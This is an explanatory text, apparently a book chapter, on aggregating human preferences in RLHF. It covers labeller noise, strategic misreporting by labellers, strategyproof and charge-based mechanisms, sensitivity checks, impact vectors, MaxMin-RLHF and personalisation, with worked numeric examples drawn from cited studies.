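Only the ratio of utility to noise affects what people choose. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) illustrates this with simulated labellers. Doubling the noise has the same effect as halving every difference in reward, so a labeller who picked the better of two options 90 per cent of the time would then pick it only 75 per cent of the time. The comparisons therefore can't distinguish someone who cares a lot and chooses carelessly from someone who cares a little and chooses carefully.

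Dong and colleagues set $\tau$ to 1 for everyone "for simplicity", and Gölz and colleagues give all users the same $\beta$. This amounts to a comparison between people, because it makes each person's noise the unit for measuring their utility. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that RLHF can learn how strong preferences are because a larger difference in utility brings the choice probability closer to 0 or 1, so fitting the probabilities also fits the differences. But the strengths can be compared between people only if their noise is the same.

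Suppose Ana prefers short answers by 1 unit and Ben prefers long ones by 1 unit, so neither length is better on average. Ana reads carefully and has a noise level of 0.25, while Ben labels answers late at night and has a noise level of 2. Ana chooses the short answer 98 per cent of the time, but Ben chooses the long one only 62 per cent of the time. Between them, they choose the short answer in 68 per cent of comparisons, so it gets the higher reward.

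Keeping a separate record for each labeller wouldn't stop the company from mistaking consistency for strength of feeling. If it fitted Ana's and Ben's utilities separately and assumed equal noise, it would estimate the strength of Ana's preference at 4 units and Ben's at 0.5, so hers would count eight times as much. RLHF counts hers only about four times as much, because it limits the influence of strong preferences. That limit gives some protection against the mistake, though it is also why RLHF didn't account for the minority's large stake in answer B.

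Aouad and colleagues describe this more precisely. When utilities are linear and the differences between answers follow a normal distribution, RLHF multiplies each person's utilities by the average variance of that person's choices. Decisive people have a low variance, so each unit of their utility counts for less. This weight falls only about as fast as the measured utilities grow, so a person's total influence rises with decisiveness and then levels off. Decisive people still count for more than hesitant people, but not in proportion to how much more decisive they are. Their claim that the most decisive people are ignored altogether in the limit is therefore wrong.

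Edgeworth's unit of pleasure, the smallest noticeable step, similarly favoured people who notice finer differences. Aouad and colleagues cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify maximising average utility, but the theorem doesn't specify how much weight each person should get, and here the noise determines those weights. Assuming equal noise might be a reasonable convention if labellers had similar training and took similar care. It is harder to defend for millions of users who may be experts or beginners, patient or in a hurry, or reading in their second language.

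A company could show labellers the same pair twice to measure how consistent each of them is, but it still wouldn't know why. One labeller may choose consistently because the subject matters to her, and another because he knows it well. A third may choose the longer answer every time to finish sooner, and the formula would count his choices as a strong preference for length.

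## Protecting AI training from strategic feedback

A labeller who picks the longer answer to finish sooner may not care how the chatbot turns out, but others may care a great deal. A teacher may want it to refuse to write essays, and a firm may want it to recommend the firm's products. If they know their choices will shape the chatbot, they may do better by choosing the answer that moves it their way, even if they prefer the other one.

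In the example with formal, friendly and joking answers, the friendly answer got the highest reward, although 60 per cent of people liked the formal one best. Suppose those people pretend to prefer the joking answer to the friendly one. The friendly answer's average share of wins then falls from 70 to 40 per cent, and the formal answer, with 60 per cent, gets the highest reward. This works even if only slightly more than a third of them lie. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that RLHF can create this incentive because it ranks answers by Borda count.

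Labellers can also exaggerate a preference without reversing it. Someone who prefers A to B by 1 unit would honestly choose A 73 per cent of the time, but could choose it every time and appear to care far more. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* explains that this second way to manipulate RLHF exists only when labellers' honest choices are partly random.

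Random errors do less damage than strategic ones. If people choose A in 75 per cent of comparisons and a tenth of all choices are then flipped by accident, A's share falls to 70 per cent. The fitted difference in reward shrinks from 1.10 to 0.85, but A still has the higher reward. Strategic errors all shift the result in one direction, so collecting more data from the same people only makes the company more confident in the wrong reward.

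A saboteur wants the chatbot to be bad and may not need to lie to make it worse. Under a strategyproof method, someone who prefers harmful answers does best by honestly choosing them. Since an incentive to be honest doesn't help here, the company has to exclude that person or limit their influence.

### A model with strategic labellers

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study a company that trains a model on comparisons from $k$ labellers. It describes each answer $x$ by $d$ numbers, called features, such as how brief or how formal the answer is. Labeller $i$ gives each feature a weight, and gets a reward from the answer equal to the weighted sum

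$$r_i(x)=\theta_{i1}\phi_1(x)+\theta_{i2}\phi_2(x)+\dots+\theta_{id}\phi_d(x).$$

Each labeller compares $n$ pairs of answers, and honest choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. A strategic labeller chooses as if they had different weights. The company wants to maximise welfare, the average of the labellers' true expected rewards.

Suppose Ana cares only about brevity and Ben only about sources, and the chatbot can give one of two answers.

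| | Brevity | Sources | Ana's reward | Ben's reward | Total | Total if Ana pretends to dislike sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If Ana and Ben both report honestly, a company that maximises the total chooses A. But if Ana claims a weight of −1 for sources, her reported reward for A falls to 0 and the company chooses B. Ana gains 0.25 and Ben loses 0.5.

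A method called MaxMin-RLHF maximises the lowest reward that any labeller gets, but this doesn't prevent the problem. If Ben instead gives brevity and sources a weight of 0.5 each, A is worth 0.5 to both Ana and Ben, and B is worth only 0.375 to Ben, so the method chooses A. Ana's lie makes it appear that A is worth nothing to her, so the method switches to B.

One labeller can do much more harm than this. Suppose there are three features and eleven labellers. Ten of them give the first feature a weight of 0.1 and ignore the rest. The eleventh cares only about the second feature and gives it a weight of 1. Answer A scores just under 1 on the first feature and 0 on the others. Answer B scores 0 on the first, 0.01 on the second, and slightly more on the third than A scores on the first.

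Nobody cares about the third feature, so the total reward is almost 1 from A and 0.01 from B. But if the eleventh labeller claims to care only about the third feature, B's reported total is slightly higher than A's. The company then trains the chatbot to give B, so the labeller gains 0.01 and the others lose all the reward they would have received from A. Kleine Buening and colleagues can replace 0.01 with any smaller number, so a single lie can eliminate any share of the welfare short of all of it.

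This case depends on one labeller having weights ten times as large as anyone else's. The lie would fail if the company rescaled each labeller's weights so that their squares added up to 1. But Ana's lie would still work, because she misreports what she wants as well as how much she wants it.

### Why strategyproof methods can waste most of the welfare

A company could insist on a method that gives no labeller a reason to lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ labellers, any such method delivers, in the worst case, at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare, which is 1 per cent for 100 labellers.

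The proof turns a vote into a training problem. Each option in the vote becomes an answer with its own feature, so labellers can rank the answers in any order. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if such a method doesn't use chance, either at most two answers can ever win or the method always follows one particular labeller.

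Suppose the method always follows Ana. She may get 1 from her favourite answer and 0.99 from her second choice, while everyone else gets almost nothing from her favourite and 1 from her second choice. The method then delivers a total of about 1 when nearly $k$ was possible. If instead only two answers can ever win, everyone may agree that two other answers are far better, and the method then delivers almost nothing.

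Methods that use chance do no better. According to Gibbard's later theorem, they can remove the incentive to misreport only if they are lotteries over rules that follow one labeller and rules under which only two answers can win. If each labeller has a different favourite, a rule that follows one labeller can choose that person's favourite over a compromise that everyone likes nearly as much as their own.

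| | Ana | Ben | Carl | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's favourite | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben's favourite | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Carl's favourite | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Compromise | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.97 |

A rule that follows one labeller never chooses the compromise. A rule limited to two answers can choose it only if it is one of those two. The company has to fix the two in advance, and any of thousands of answers could turn out to be the compromise, so the total is almost always 1 or less.

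No method can improve on this bound, but the very crude method of following a labeller drawn at random reaches it if nobody's rewards are negative. Each person then has a $1/k$ chance of getting their favourite answer, which guarantees at least $1/k$ of the best possible welfare. Gölz and colleagues' guarantee for Nash learning doesn't get worse as the number of labellers grows, but it assumes that every labeller is honest.

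### The median, one feature at a time

Kleine Buening and colleagues then look for a method that works well when labellers can't have just any preferences. They call it the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeller's choices most likely. It has five steps:

1. Estimate each labeller's weights separately from that labeller's own comparisons.
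2. Around each estimate, mark out a confidence set $C_i$ of weights that the labeller might plausibly have. The set shrinks as the labeller compares more pairs.
3. Take one possible set of weights for each labeller and find the median weight for each feature. Do this for every combination of possible weights.
4. Score each chatbot the company could train by the lowest expected reward it gets under any of these medians.
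5. Choose the chatbot with the highest score.

If $z_\pi$ is the list of average features in the answers of chatbot $\pi$, the method chooses

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{\theta_1\in C_1,\dots,\theta_k\in C_k}\;\mathrm{med}(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k)\cdot z_\pi .$$

The dot product multiplies each median weight by the matching feature and adds up the results. The method is pessimistic because it uses the lowest score, so it avoids chatbots that look good only because the company has little data about them.

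The median alone wouldn't stop Ana from lying about sources. Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume that the lists $z_\pi$ form a box, meaning the company can set each feature anywhere in its range, regardless of the others. The best chatbot then has as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight, and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one. Training becomes a separate vote on whether to have more or less of each feature. If Ana wants more brevity, claiming to want less can only hurt her, and claiming to want it ten times as much doesn't change which side of zero the median is on.

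The box also rules out the cases behind the $1/k$ bound. In that proof each answer had its own feature, so the company couldn't make one answer more likely without making others less likely. In the table with brevity and sources, Ana lied because she could get more brevity only by giving up Ben's sources. If one answer could score 0.75 on brevity and 0.5 on sources, Ana and Ben would both get what they wanted, and Ana would have no reason to lie.

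### What the median method guarantees

With probability at least $1-\delta$, labeller $i$ can gain no more by lying than a constant times

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The number $\kappa_i$ is small if the labeller's comparisons cover every kind of chatbot that the company might train. To halve the limit, each labeller has to compare about four times as many pairs. The gain isn't exactly zero because the company has to estimate the weights. It may estimate a small positive weight as negative by chance, and a labeller can guard against this by exaggerating. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that such exaggeration doesn't weaken their guarantee about welfare.

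That guarantee says the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}}+k\,c\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $c$ measures how well the comparisons cover the best chatbot. The first term comes from using a median instead of an average, and the second from having limited data. More labellers reduce the first term but increase the second. If the company doubles the number of labellers, each has to compare about four times as many pairs to keep the second term the same, so the company needs eight times as many comparisons in total.

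The first term relies on the claim that, if labellers' weights are independent draws from a distribution with few extreme values, the median of many draws will be close to their average. This isn't true in general. If 80 per cent of labellers give a feature a weight of 1 and the other 20 per cent give it −10, the average weight is −1.2 but the median is 1, and adding more labellers in the same proportions doesn't close the gap. The method would then train the chatbot to have as much of the feature as possible, although less of it would be better on average. The guarantee holds if the distribution's average and median are the same, for example because disagreements are symmetric. The same condition justified the sign estimator, and it fails when a minority has an unusually large stake.

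It is also a strong assumption that the features form a box, meaning that each can vary over its full range independently of the others. A company can probably change how formal a chatbot is without changing how accurate it is, but it can't make every answer both as short and as thorough as possible, or help with every request while refusing dangerous ones. The method sets each feature to one end of its range, so no weight on length suits someone who likes answers of medium length. The company could add a feature for closeness to medium length, but that feature would depend on length, so the features would no longer form a box. Reward models in practice use thousands of learned features, and there is no reason to expect those to form a box either.

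The median method is most useful when there are a few separate questions of style or policy and each labeller answers many comparisons. It is not evidence that a company could make ordinary RLHF strategyproof with little downside.

### Charging groups for their influence

Another approach is to count how much people care but charge them for their effect on others. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine several groups, such as hospitals in one city, that share the cost of adapting a chatbot. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The provider trains the chatbot to maximise the sum of the groups' expected rewards, each multiplied by the group's size, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

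Without charges, a group can nearly always gain by lying. If it likes some answers better than others but gets at least a little reward from every answer, it can report a lower reward for its least favourite. The chatbot will then give that answer less often, whatever the other groups report.

Sun and colleagues therefore adapt the Clarke tax. Let $V_{-i}(\pi)$ be the total value of chatbot $\pi$ to all groups except $i$, minus the penalty for movement. If $\pi^*$ is the finished chatbot and $\pi_{-i}$ is the one the provider would have trained without group $i$, the group pays

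$$V_{-i}(\pi_{-i})-V_{-i}(\pi^*).$$

In one example, two hospitals each have size 1. The first gets a reward of 1 from a formal answer and 0.5 from a friendly one, and the second gets 0 and 1, respectively. The chatbot starts by giving each answer half the time, and the penalty is half the KL divergence.

| First hospital's report | Formal answers | Its true expected reward | Its charge | Reward minus charge |
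|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 27% | 0.634 | 0.041 | 0.593 |
| Claims 0 for the friendly answer | 50% | 0.750 | 0.217 | 0.533 |

The lie makes the chatbot more formal, but the hospital pays more for this change than it is worth to the hospital. Sun and colleagues prove that, under this charge, a group always does best by reporting its rewards and size honestly, whatever the other groups report, and that an honest group never ends up with a negative balance. For common penalties such as the KL divergence, any other charge that makes honesty best differs from this one only by an amount that the group's own report can't affect. If the reward the provider uses for each answer differs from the reported one by at most $\epsilon$, a group of size $w$ can gain at most $2w\epsilon$ by misreporting its rewards.

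Calculating the exact charges requires an extra training run for every group. The provider could instead use versions of the chatbot saved during the main run, which requires no extra training but no longer strictly guarantees honesty. Or it could stop the extra runs early, which preserves the guarantee, but the provider may sometimes have to pay a group.

Sun and colleagues tested the charges on Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Two reward models, one for harmlessness and one for humour, represented two groups with different preferences. In a second test, one group preferred faithful summaries and the other preferred good ones. Without the charges, each group gained by overstating its size or exaggerating its differences from the other group, but the charges made honest reporting the best choice. The tests confirm that the arithmetic works with real models, but they don't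 show how people would respond, since no people took part.

### Paying to shape the output

*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) describes an auction in which bidders influence what a chatbot writes. For every token, which is a word or part of a word, each bidder's own language model gives a probability distribution, and the auction combines these distributions according to the bids. For example, suppose a hotel chain bids 3 and its model gives "beach" a probability of 80 per cent as the next word, while a museum bids 1 and its model gives "beach" 20 per cent. An average weighted by bids is 65 per cent. If the hotel chain raises its bid to 9, the average rises to 74 per cent.

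Dütting and colleagues show that if a higher bid always moves the result towards what the bidder wants, the auction can use charges like those in Vickrey's second-price auction. These charges address the bids, but Sun and colleagues point out that a bidder can still misreport the distribution it wants. *Online Advertisements with LLMs* (2023) adds that bidding on every token requires a lot of communication and proposes that advertisers bid only on the finished text. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) also addresses advertising, with an auction meant to make honest reports worthwhile.

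Bidders who can spend more get more influence in these auctions. That may be acceptable for advertising, where companies already compete with money, but much less so for deciding how a chatbot discusses religion or welfare benefits.

Wealth can still matter in Sun and colleagues' scheme, even though it puts everyone's rewards on a scale with a fixed maximum or a fixed total, which stops a rich group of ten people from reporting larger rewards than a poor group of ten. The proof assumes that one unit of reward is worth exactly one unit of money to every group. In the example, the lie raises the first hospital's reward by 0.116 and its charge by 0.176, so the hospital gains by lying if it is rich enough to pay more than about 1.5 for a unit of reward. The provider could make honesty worthwhile again by letting groups state their rewards in money, but the richer hospital would then count for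 more, as Carl did under the original Clarke tax. Income weights could correct for this if the provider knew each group's finances.

A company can also pay its labellers instead of charging them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes older methods for rewarding honest opinions when nobody can check the answers. A simple one pays two labellers when they agree. Another, Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Such payments can encourage an indifferent labeller to read carefully, but a few dollars are unlikely to persuade a firm to give up a lucrative recommendation. Paying for agreement also gives people with unusual tastes a reason to hide them.

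### Do labellers actually lie?

There is much less evidence of strategic misreporting in deployed systems than there is theory about it. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove what a labeller could gain, and Sun and colleagues simulate it, but neither group observed real people trying to steer a chatbot. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic once they understand how the company combines their answers, which is a reasonable claim about their incentives but doesn't show how they behave.

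We know more about labelling errors in general than about strategic feedback. Fujisawa and colleagues (2025) report substantial noise in Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback Through Provably Robust Model Alignment*. Removing the comparisons that seemed mislabelled significantly improved the models trained on the rest. But wrong labels may come from haste, unclear instructions or honest disagreement, and this result gives no evidence of deliberate manipulation.

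Lies would also be hard to spot. Some people might really dislike sources, as Ana claims to, so her comparisons alone couldn't show that she was lying. A company could test for strategic answers by telling some labellers, chosen at random, that their choices will train the next model and telling others that their choices are only for research. If the first group made more extreme choices about contested topics, that would be some evidence of exaggeration. Bohm's experiment with the television programme used a similar comparison and found little misreporting, though the stakes were only a few kronor.

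### Annotators, users and organised groups

Paid annotators often have little to gain from changing a chatbot they may never use. They want to finish quickly and keep their jobs, so carelessness and guessing what the employer wants are probably bigger problems than strategic feedback. The company knows who they are and can collect thousands of comparisons from each, so it can estimate individual weights. But the company chooses whom to hire, and even honest annotators may have different preferences than the public.

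Users care more about the result because they have to live with it, but a single user among millions has almost no influence and therefore little reason to lie strategically. Most users also compare too few answers for the median method to estimate their weights. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing users answers from two models, one known to be better, and giving more weight to users who tend to prefer the better model's answers. This can identify people who click at random, but not someone who answers easy comparisons honestly and lies about a contested one. It may also reduce the influence of people who sincerely prefer the weaker model's style.

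Organised groups are the most serious concern, because a firm or political campaign may have a lot to gain and can coordinate many people or accounts. Suppose 1,000 honest labellers vote on one feature under the median method, with 550 wanting more of it and 450 wanting less. A campaign that adds 101 accounts to the losing side reverses the result. Strategyproofness doesn't prevent this, because it only ensures that no single labeller can gain by lying, and these accounts may all be reporting what the campaign really wants. Charges are vulnerable too, since two groups can exaggerate together, as Ana and Ben did under the Clarke tax. For open feedback systems, checking that each account belongs to a different person may therefore matter more than the choice of formula.

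## Checking a summed objective, and the alternatives to it

Anyone who uses a sum has to choose weights, scales and whose reports to trust, and these choices are hard to justify fully. Changing one choice at a time and recalculating the total at least shows which ones matter. The results for the bypass are as follows.

| Change | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2,000 | no bypass |
| Weight money by income, with $\varepsilon = 1$ | +7,750 | bypass |
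| Give everyone the same range, from 0 to 1 | 2 to 1 in favour | bypass |
| Leave out Ana | −5,000 | no bypass |
| Leave out Ben | −3,000 | no bypass |
| Leave out Carl | +4,000 | bypass |
| Count no claim above 3,000 | +1,000 | bypass |
| Use what Carl would pay, not what he would accept | +500 | bypass |

Five of the seven changes reverse the decision, so the council shouldn't rely on the −2,000 alone. The right response depends on which changes reverse it.

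### Weights, scales and options

The council can start by varying the income elasticity $\varepsilon$ across the range of values that people seriously defend. If the total changes sign within that range, it fails this check. The bypass total changes sign at about 0.22, which is a problem only if the council thinks a value that low might be right.

Next, it can replace money with each of the rescaling rules. With only two options, every rule gives Ana, Ben and Carl equal influence, so the road wins two to one. The income weights also favour the road, but they are based on the assumption that money matters less to Carl, while the rescaling rules leave out the size of his loss. A company can run a similar check by refitting its reward model after rescaling each labeller's preferences, or after changing its assumptions about how consistently each labeller chooses.

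Adding or dropping an option is a useful check for any rule that rescales or ranks. The rule fails if an option nobody would choose changes the order of the others, as route Z did. Near-copies of an option can also change the result, as when the engineer split route X into three versions with different lamp posts.

Voting theorists call two options clones if nobody ranks a third option between them. The friendly and joking answers in the earlier RLHF example were clones, and adding the joking one moved the friendly answer ahead of the formal one. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) note that near-identical answers may be quite common in chatbot training and that the Borda count handles clones badly. A company could add a lightly reworded copy of one answer to its data, refit the reward model, and see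 whether the other answers change order.

### One party at a time

Recalculating the sum with one person left out at a time shows whose report changes the result. The Clarke tax uses the same calculation to set each person's charge. For the bypass, only leaving out Carl changes the result, so the council should spend its time checking his 6,000 rather than Ben's 1,000. If Carl really would lose 6,000, the sum is working as intended, even though the decision depends on one person.

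This check needs good data about each person. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Zachary Wojtowicz, Michelle Si, Finale Doshi-Velez and Ariel Procaccia use people's real choices in four domains to estimate how each participant's presence affects every other participant. They tested the reliability of these estimates by splitting each person's choices into random halves and making the estimates once from each half. The two sets had a correlation of 0.90 for choices about kidney patients but only 0.08 for trolley problems. For trolley problems, a company that acted on one person's apparent influence would mostly be acting on noise.

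One check for exaggeration is to cap the largest reports and see whether the decision changes. The bypass decision changes once the cap falls below 4,000, so it depends on the part of Carl's claim above that amount. With ratings, a company can compare the mean with the median, which exaggeration affects much less. If a result holds only for the mean, it may depend on a few extreme ratings, though those may be sincere.

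### What people say and what they do

The town can compare Ana's 3,000 with the extra rent that people pay for flats on quiet streets. A company can compare the answers users choose in a test with the ones they read to the end or come back to. If the two measures conflict, the company should find out why before training on either.

Behaviour isn't always the better guide. Someone who scrolls through a chatbot's answers until two in the morning may wish it had stopped earlier. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that people rely on shortcuts, misjudge probabilities and respond to how a choice is presented. It also cites Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's finding that even a preference for simpler explanations can't rule out the absurd possibility that someone always acts against their own preferences.

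An easier check is to ask people the same question twice. In the kidney data, 23 per cent of comparisons repeated one the person had already answered, and people changed their answers on 6.9 per cent of these. No model of their preferences could predict more than 93.1 per cent of their answers to repeated questions, however much data it had.

### Each group's result beside the total

Finally, anyone who publishes a total can also publish what each group gains or loses. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows why this matters for reward models. The researchers used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different tastes, trained one reward model on both, and measured how often it agreed with each group. The last column below weights the two groups by their sizes in the training data.

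| Majority to minority | Agreement with majority | Agreement with minority | Average weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

A company that reported only the weighted average would see almost no difference between the first and last rows, even though the reward model in the last row matches the minority's preferences less often than a coin toss would.

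A town can do the same by reporting the gains and losses of tenants, drivers and people on low incomes separately. The choice of groups matters, because a loss to night-shift workers won't show up in a table arranged by income.

### The impact vector

If a sum fails these checks, a company may want to put limits on it or replace it. Wojtowicz and colleagues offer a way to compare several alternatives. They assume, as in the model with strategic labellers, that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features. An AI model then faces a series of choices between two options. Let $\alpha_z$ be the first option's features minus the second's in choice $z$, and let $p_z$ be the probability that the model picks the first. The model's impact vector is

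$$\psi=\text{average over all choices } z \text{ of }\left(p_z-\tfrac12\right)\alpha_z .$$

The vector $\psi$ measures how much more of each feature the model delivers than a coin toss would. If $\theta_n$ is person $n$'s list of weights for these features, their welfare from the model is $\theta_n\cdot\psi$, and a coin toss counts as zero.

Suppose a chatbot faces two kinds of choice equally often. In one, the first answer scores 4 higher on brevity, and in the other, it scores 4 higher on sources. Each part of the impact vector can then range from −1 to 1. For brevity, always choosing the longer answer gives −1 and always choosing the shorter one gives 1. Ana's weights for brevity and sources are 2 and 1, Ben's are 1 and 2, and Carl's are −4 and 1. Everyone likes sources, so each rule below sets the sources part to 1, and the rules differ only on brevity.

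| Rule | Brevity | Ana | Ben | Carl | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | −1 | −1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Majority vote on each choice | 1 | 3 | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| Follow one person, drawn at random | 0.33 | 1.67 | 2.33 | −0.33 | 3.67 |
| Largest total with nobody below 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Best result for the worst-off person | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The model gets the largest total by picking the option with the higher sum of utilities in every choice. The other rules are harder to compare by the model's internal parameters, because welfare depends on those in a complicated way. But welfare is linear in the impact vector, and the possible impact vectors form a convex shape with flat sides. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that each impact vector inside this shape corresponds to a single setting of the parameters that affect the model's choices. A designer can therefore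 decide first how the model should affect people, and then work out which model would have that effect.

### Voting query by query

In this setting, some strategyproof rules treat everyone alike, such as holding a separate vote on each choice the model will face. A person's welfare is the sum of what they get from all the choices, and their vote on a choice affects only that choice and can only push it towards the option they voted for, so nobody gains by lying. Exaggeration doesn't help either, because a vote records only which option a person prefers. Any rule for deciding the votes works, including simple majority, as long as extra votes for an option never make the model less likely to choose it.

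Unlike the median method, this one doesn't need features that the company can adjust independently, because people vote on choices rather than features. But the company still needs to know how everyone would vote. No one can vote on millions of questions, so the company would have to predict most votes from a sample, and Wojtowicz and colleagues leave aside the errors in those predictions.

Another strategyproof rule is random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one person drawn at random. The company can implement it without an actual lottery by training a single model whose random choices give each person the same expected welfare as the lottery would, or as close to it as the company likes.

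If the training questions are typical of those the model will face, ordinary RLHF delivers the same expected welfare as a system that answers each question by asking a random labeller. If labellers always choose the option they prefer, RLHF is also strategyproof. This result differs from the example in which people who liked the formal answer gained by lying, because the chatbot there gave the answer with the highest reward. Here it chooses between two options with the probabilities that the rewards imply.

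The weakness of random dictatorship is that it ignores how much people care. If Carl's weight on brevity were −100 instead of −4, the chatbot would behave the same way, and the total would be about −28, although 101 was possible. In the earlier setting, where rewards couldn't be negative, drawing a dictator at random guaranteed each labeller's share of the welfare. That guarantee doesn't hold here because rewards can be negative.

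### Limits on harm

A designer can also maximise the total while requiring that nobody's welfare falls below a floor. In the table, the largest total leaves Ana at −1. A floor of 0 raises her to 0 and reduces the total from 5 to 4.5.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the result also maximises a weighted sum, in which each person's weight is

$$w_n+\eta_n .$$

Here $w_n$ is the person's original weight, and $\eta_n$ is positive only if they are exactly at their floor. In the example, Ana's weight rises from 1 to 1.5. The extra 0.5 is also the rate at which the total falls as her floor rises, so raising her floor by 0.1 would reduce the total by 0.05.

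The floor can be 0, the welfare a person would get from a random dictatorship, or a limit on losses, such as 5 per cent of the most that person could gain. It can also apply to groups. A more demanding version lets a person lose something if society gains enough in return. Another version limits how much everyone else may lose when the model accommodates one person.

Floors give people a new reason to lie. If Ana claimed a weight of 2.5 for brevity, the floor would stop the chatbot from going below −0.4, which would raise her true welfare from 0 to 0.2. The company would need a way to check people's claims that the model harms them.

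### Results from kidneys, food, chatbots and trolleys

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied these rules to real choices about which patients should get a kidney, which organisations should receive donated food, which chatbot answers are better, and whom a vehicle should spare in an accident. The number of features ranged from 5 for kidneys to 20 for accidents. The food data came from only 19 people, and the chatbot data from 2,387.

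| Choices | Average lead of the majority's option | Welfare lost by random dictatorship | New choices predicted correctly | Welfare lost by wrongly assuming linear utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 66 points | 15.7% | 87.8% | 1.1% |
| Chatbot answers | 60 points | 26.0% | 74.5% | 4.0% |
| Food distribution | 52 points | 31.0% | 79.5% | 0.9% |
| Trolley problems | 41 points | 41.8% | 60.1% | 1.7% |

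Random dictatorship loses more welfare where people disagree more. A loss of 42 per cent is large, although Wojtowicz and colleagues' description of the losses as limited is fair compared with the worst case. For chatbot answers, maximising the total, RLHF and random dictatorship each left some people worse off than a coin toss would have. The harm floors prevented this but lowered the average, mostly because of the protection they gave to a few people.

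To test the assumption of linear utilities, they added a squared term for each feature, so that a tenth extra year of life could matter less than the first. This clearly improved predictions only for kidneys, where accuracy rose to 89.1 per cent. The last column shows how much welfare a designer would lose by assuming linear utilities if the squared version were true. These losses are small, so the conclusions don't seem to depend much on this assumption.

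A bigger worry is that the method may measure individual preferences poorly. For trolley problems, the fitted preferences predicted new choices worse than always guessing 50 per cent, under a score that penalises confident errors. Such errors make people seem to disagree more than they do, so the 41.8 per cent may be too high. The method also treats consistent choices as strong preferences, as do the other methods based on the Bradley-Terry formula.

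### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues replace the sum with the maximin rule, applied to groups. Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, first sorts people into a chosen number of groups. To do this, it starts with one reward model per group, assigns each person to the model that best predicts their choices, refits the models, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It then trains a single chatbot in small steps, at each step finding the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusting the chatbot to raise that group's reward.

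They tested the method on Tulu2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 simulated the users and judged the answers. The table shows how often each trained chatbot beat the original model.

| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF: first group | MaxMin-RLHF: second group | RLHF with a 10-to-1 majority: majority | RLHF with a 10-to-1 majority: minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5% | 60.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
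| P2 | 54.5% | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| P3 | 57.8% | 55.6% | 56.0% | 45.0% |

The minority does 10 to 15 points better with MaxMin-RLHF in all three cases, and the majority does no worse. Each test used only 50 questions, so a difference of two or three points means little. The majority may also do worse when the groups want incompatible things.

The method works poorly when the minority is small. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated an experiment with film reviews in which most users wanted positive reviews and the rest wanted short ones. The minority did roughly as well as the majority only once it made up about 20 per cent of users, because below that its reward model had too little data. They propose using everyone's data to learn the traits that all groups care about, and each group's own data only to estimate how much it values each trait. This raised win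 rates by up to 20 per cent. *MPO* (2025) adds that MaxMin-RLHF can be unstable and take a lot of computation to train, since it has to balance several reward models.

Maximin requires comparing how well off the groups are, but comparisons between answers show only differences in reward, and better data can't change that. If we add 3 to every reward in one group's model, it predicts the same choices, but the group now looks better off and maximin may stop protecting it. The methods in the earlier table's rows for harm floors and for the worst-off person avoid this by setting the value of a coin toss at zero for everyone. That is also a convention, but people can see it and object to it.

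Mukherjee and colleagues also prove that, in their model, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose ideal chatbot would be the most random. That group could have weak preferences rather than a lot to lose.

### A different model for each person

If Ana wants short answers and Ben wants sources, a company can give each a chatbot that suits them. It might train a small add-on for each user, or give a shared reward model information about who is asking. No one then has to weigh Ana's gain against Ben's loss. A company can also train one model per group, and *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues for keeping groups' preferences separate, at least during reward learning. For tone, length and format, personalisation is usually better than any way of adding up people's preferences.

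But it works only when an answer affects nobody except the person who asked for it. If Carl's chatbot helps him write a false complaint about Ana, the answer may suit Carl perfectly, but it also affects Ana. Even if two patients each have a personalised model, a hospital can't give them both the same kidney, and the town can't build the bypass only for Ana. These decisions bind everyone, so people need a shared rule for them.

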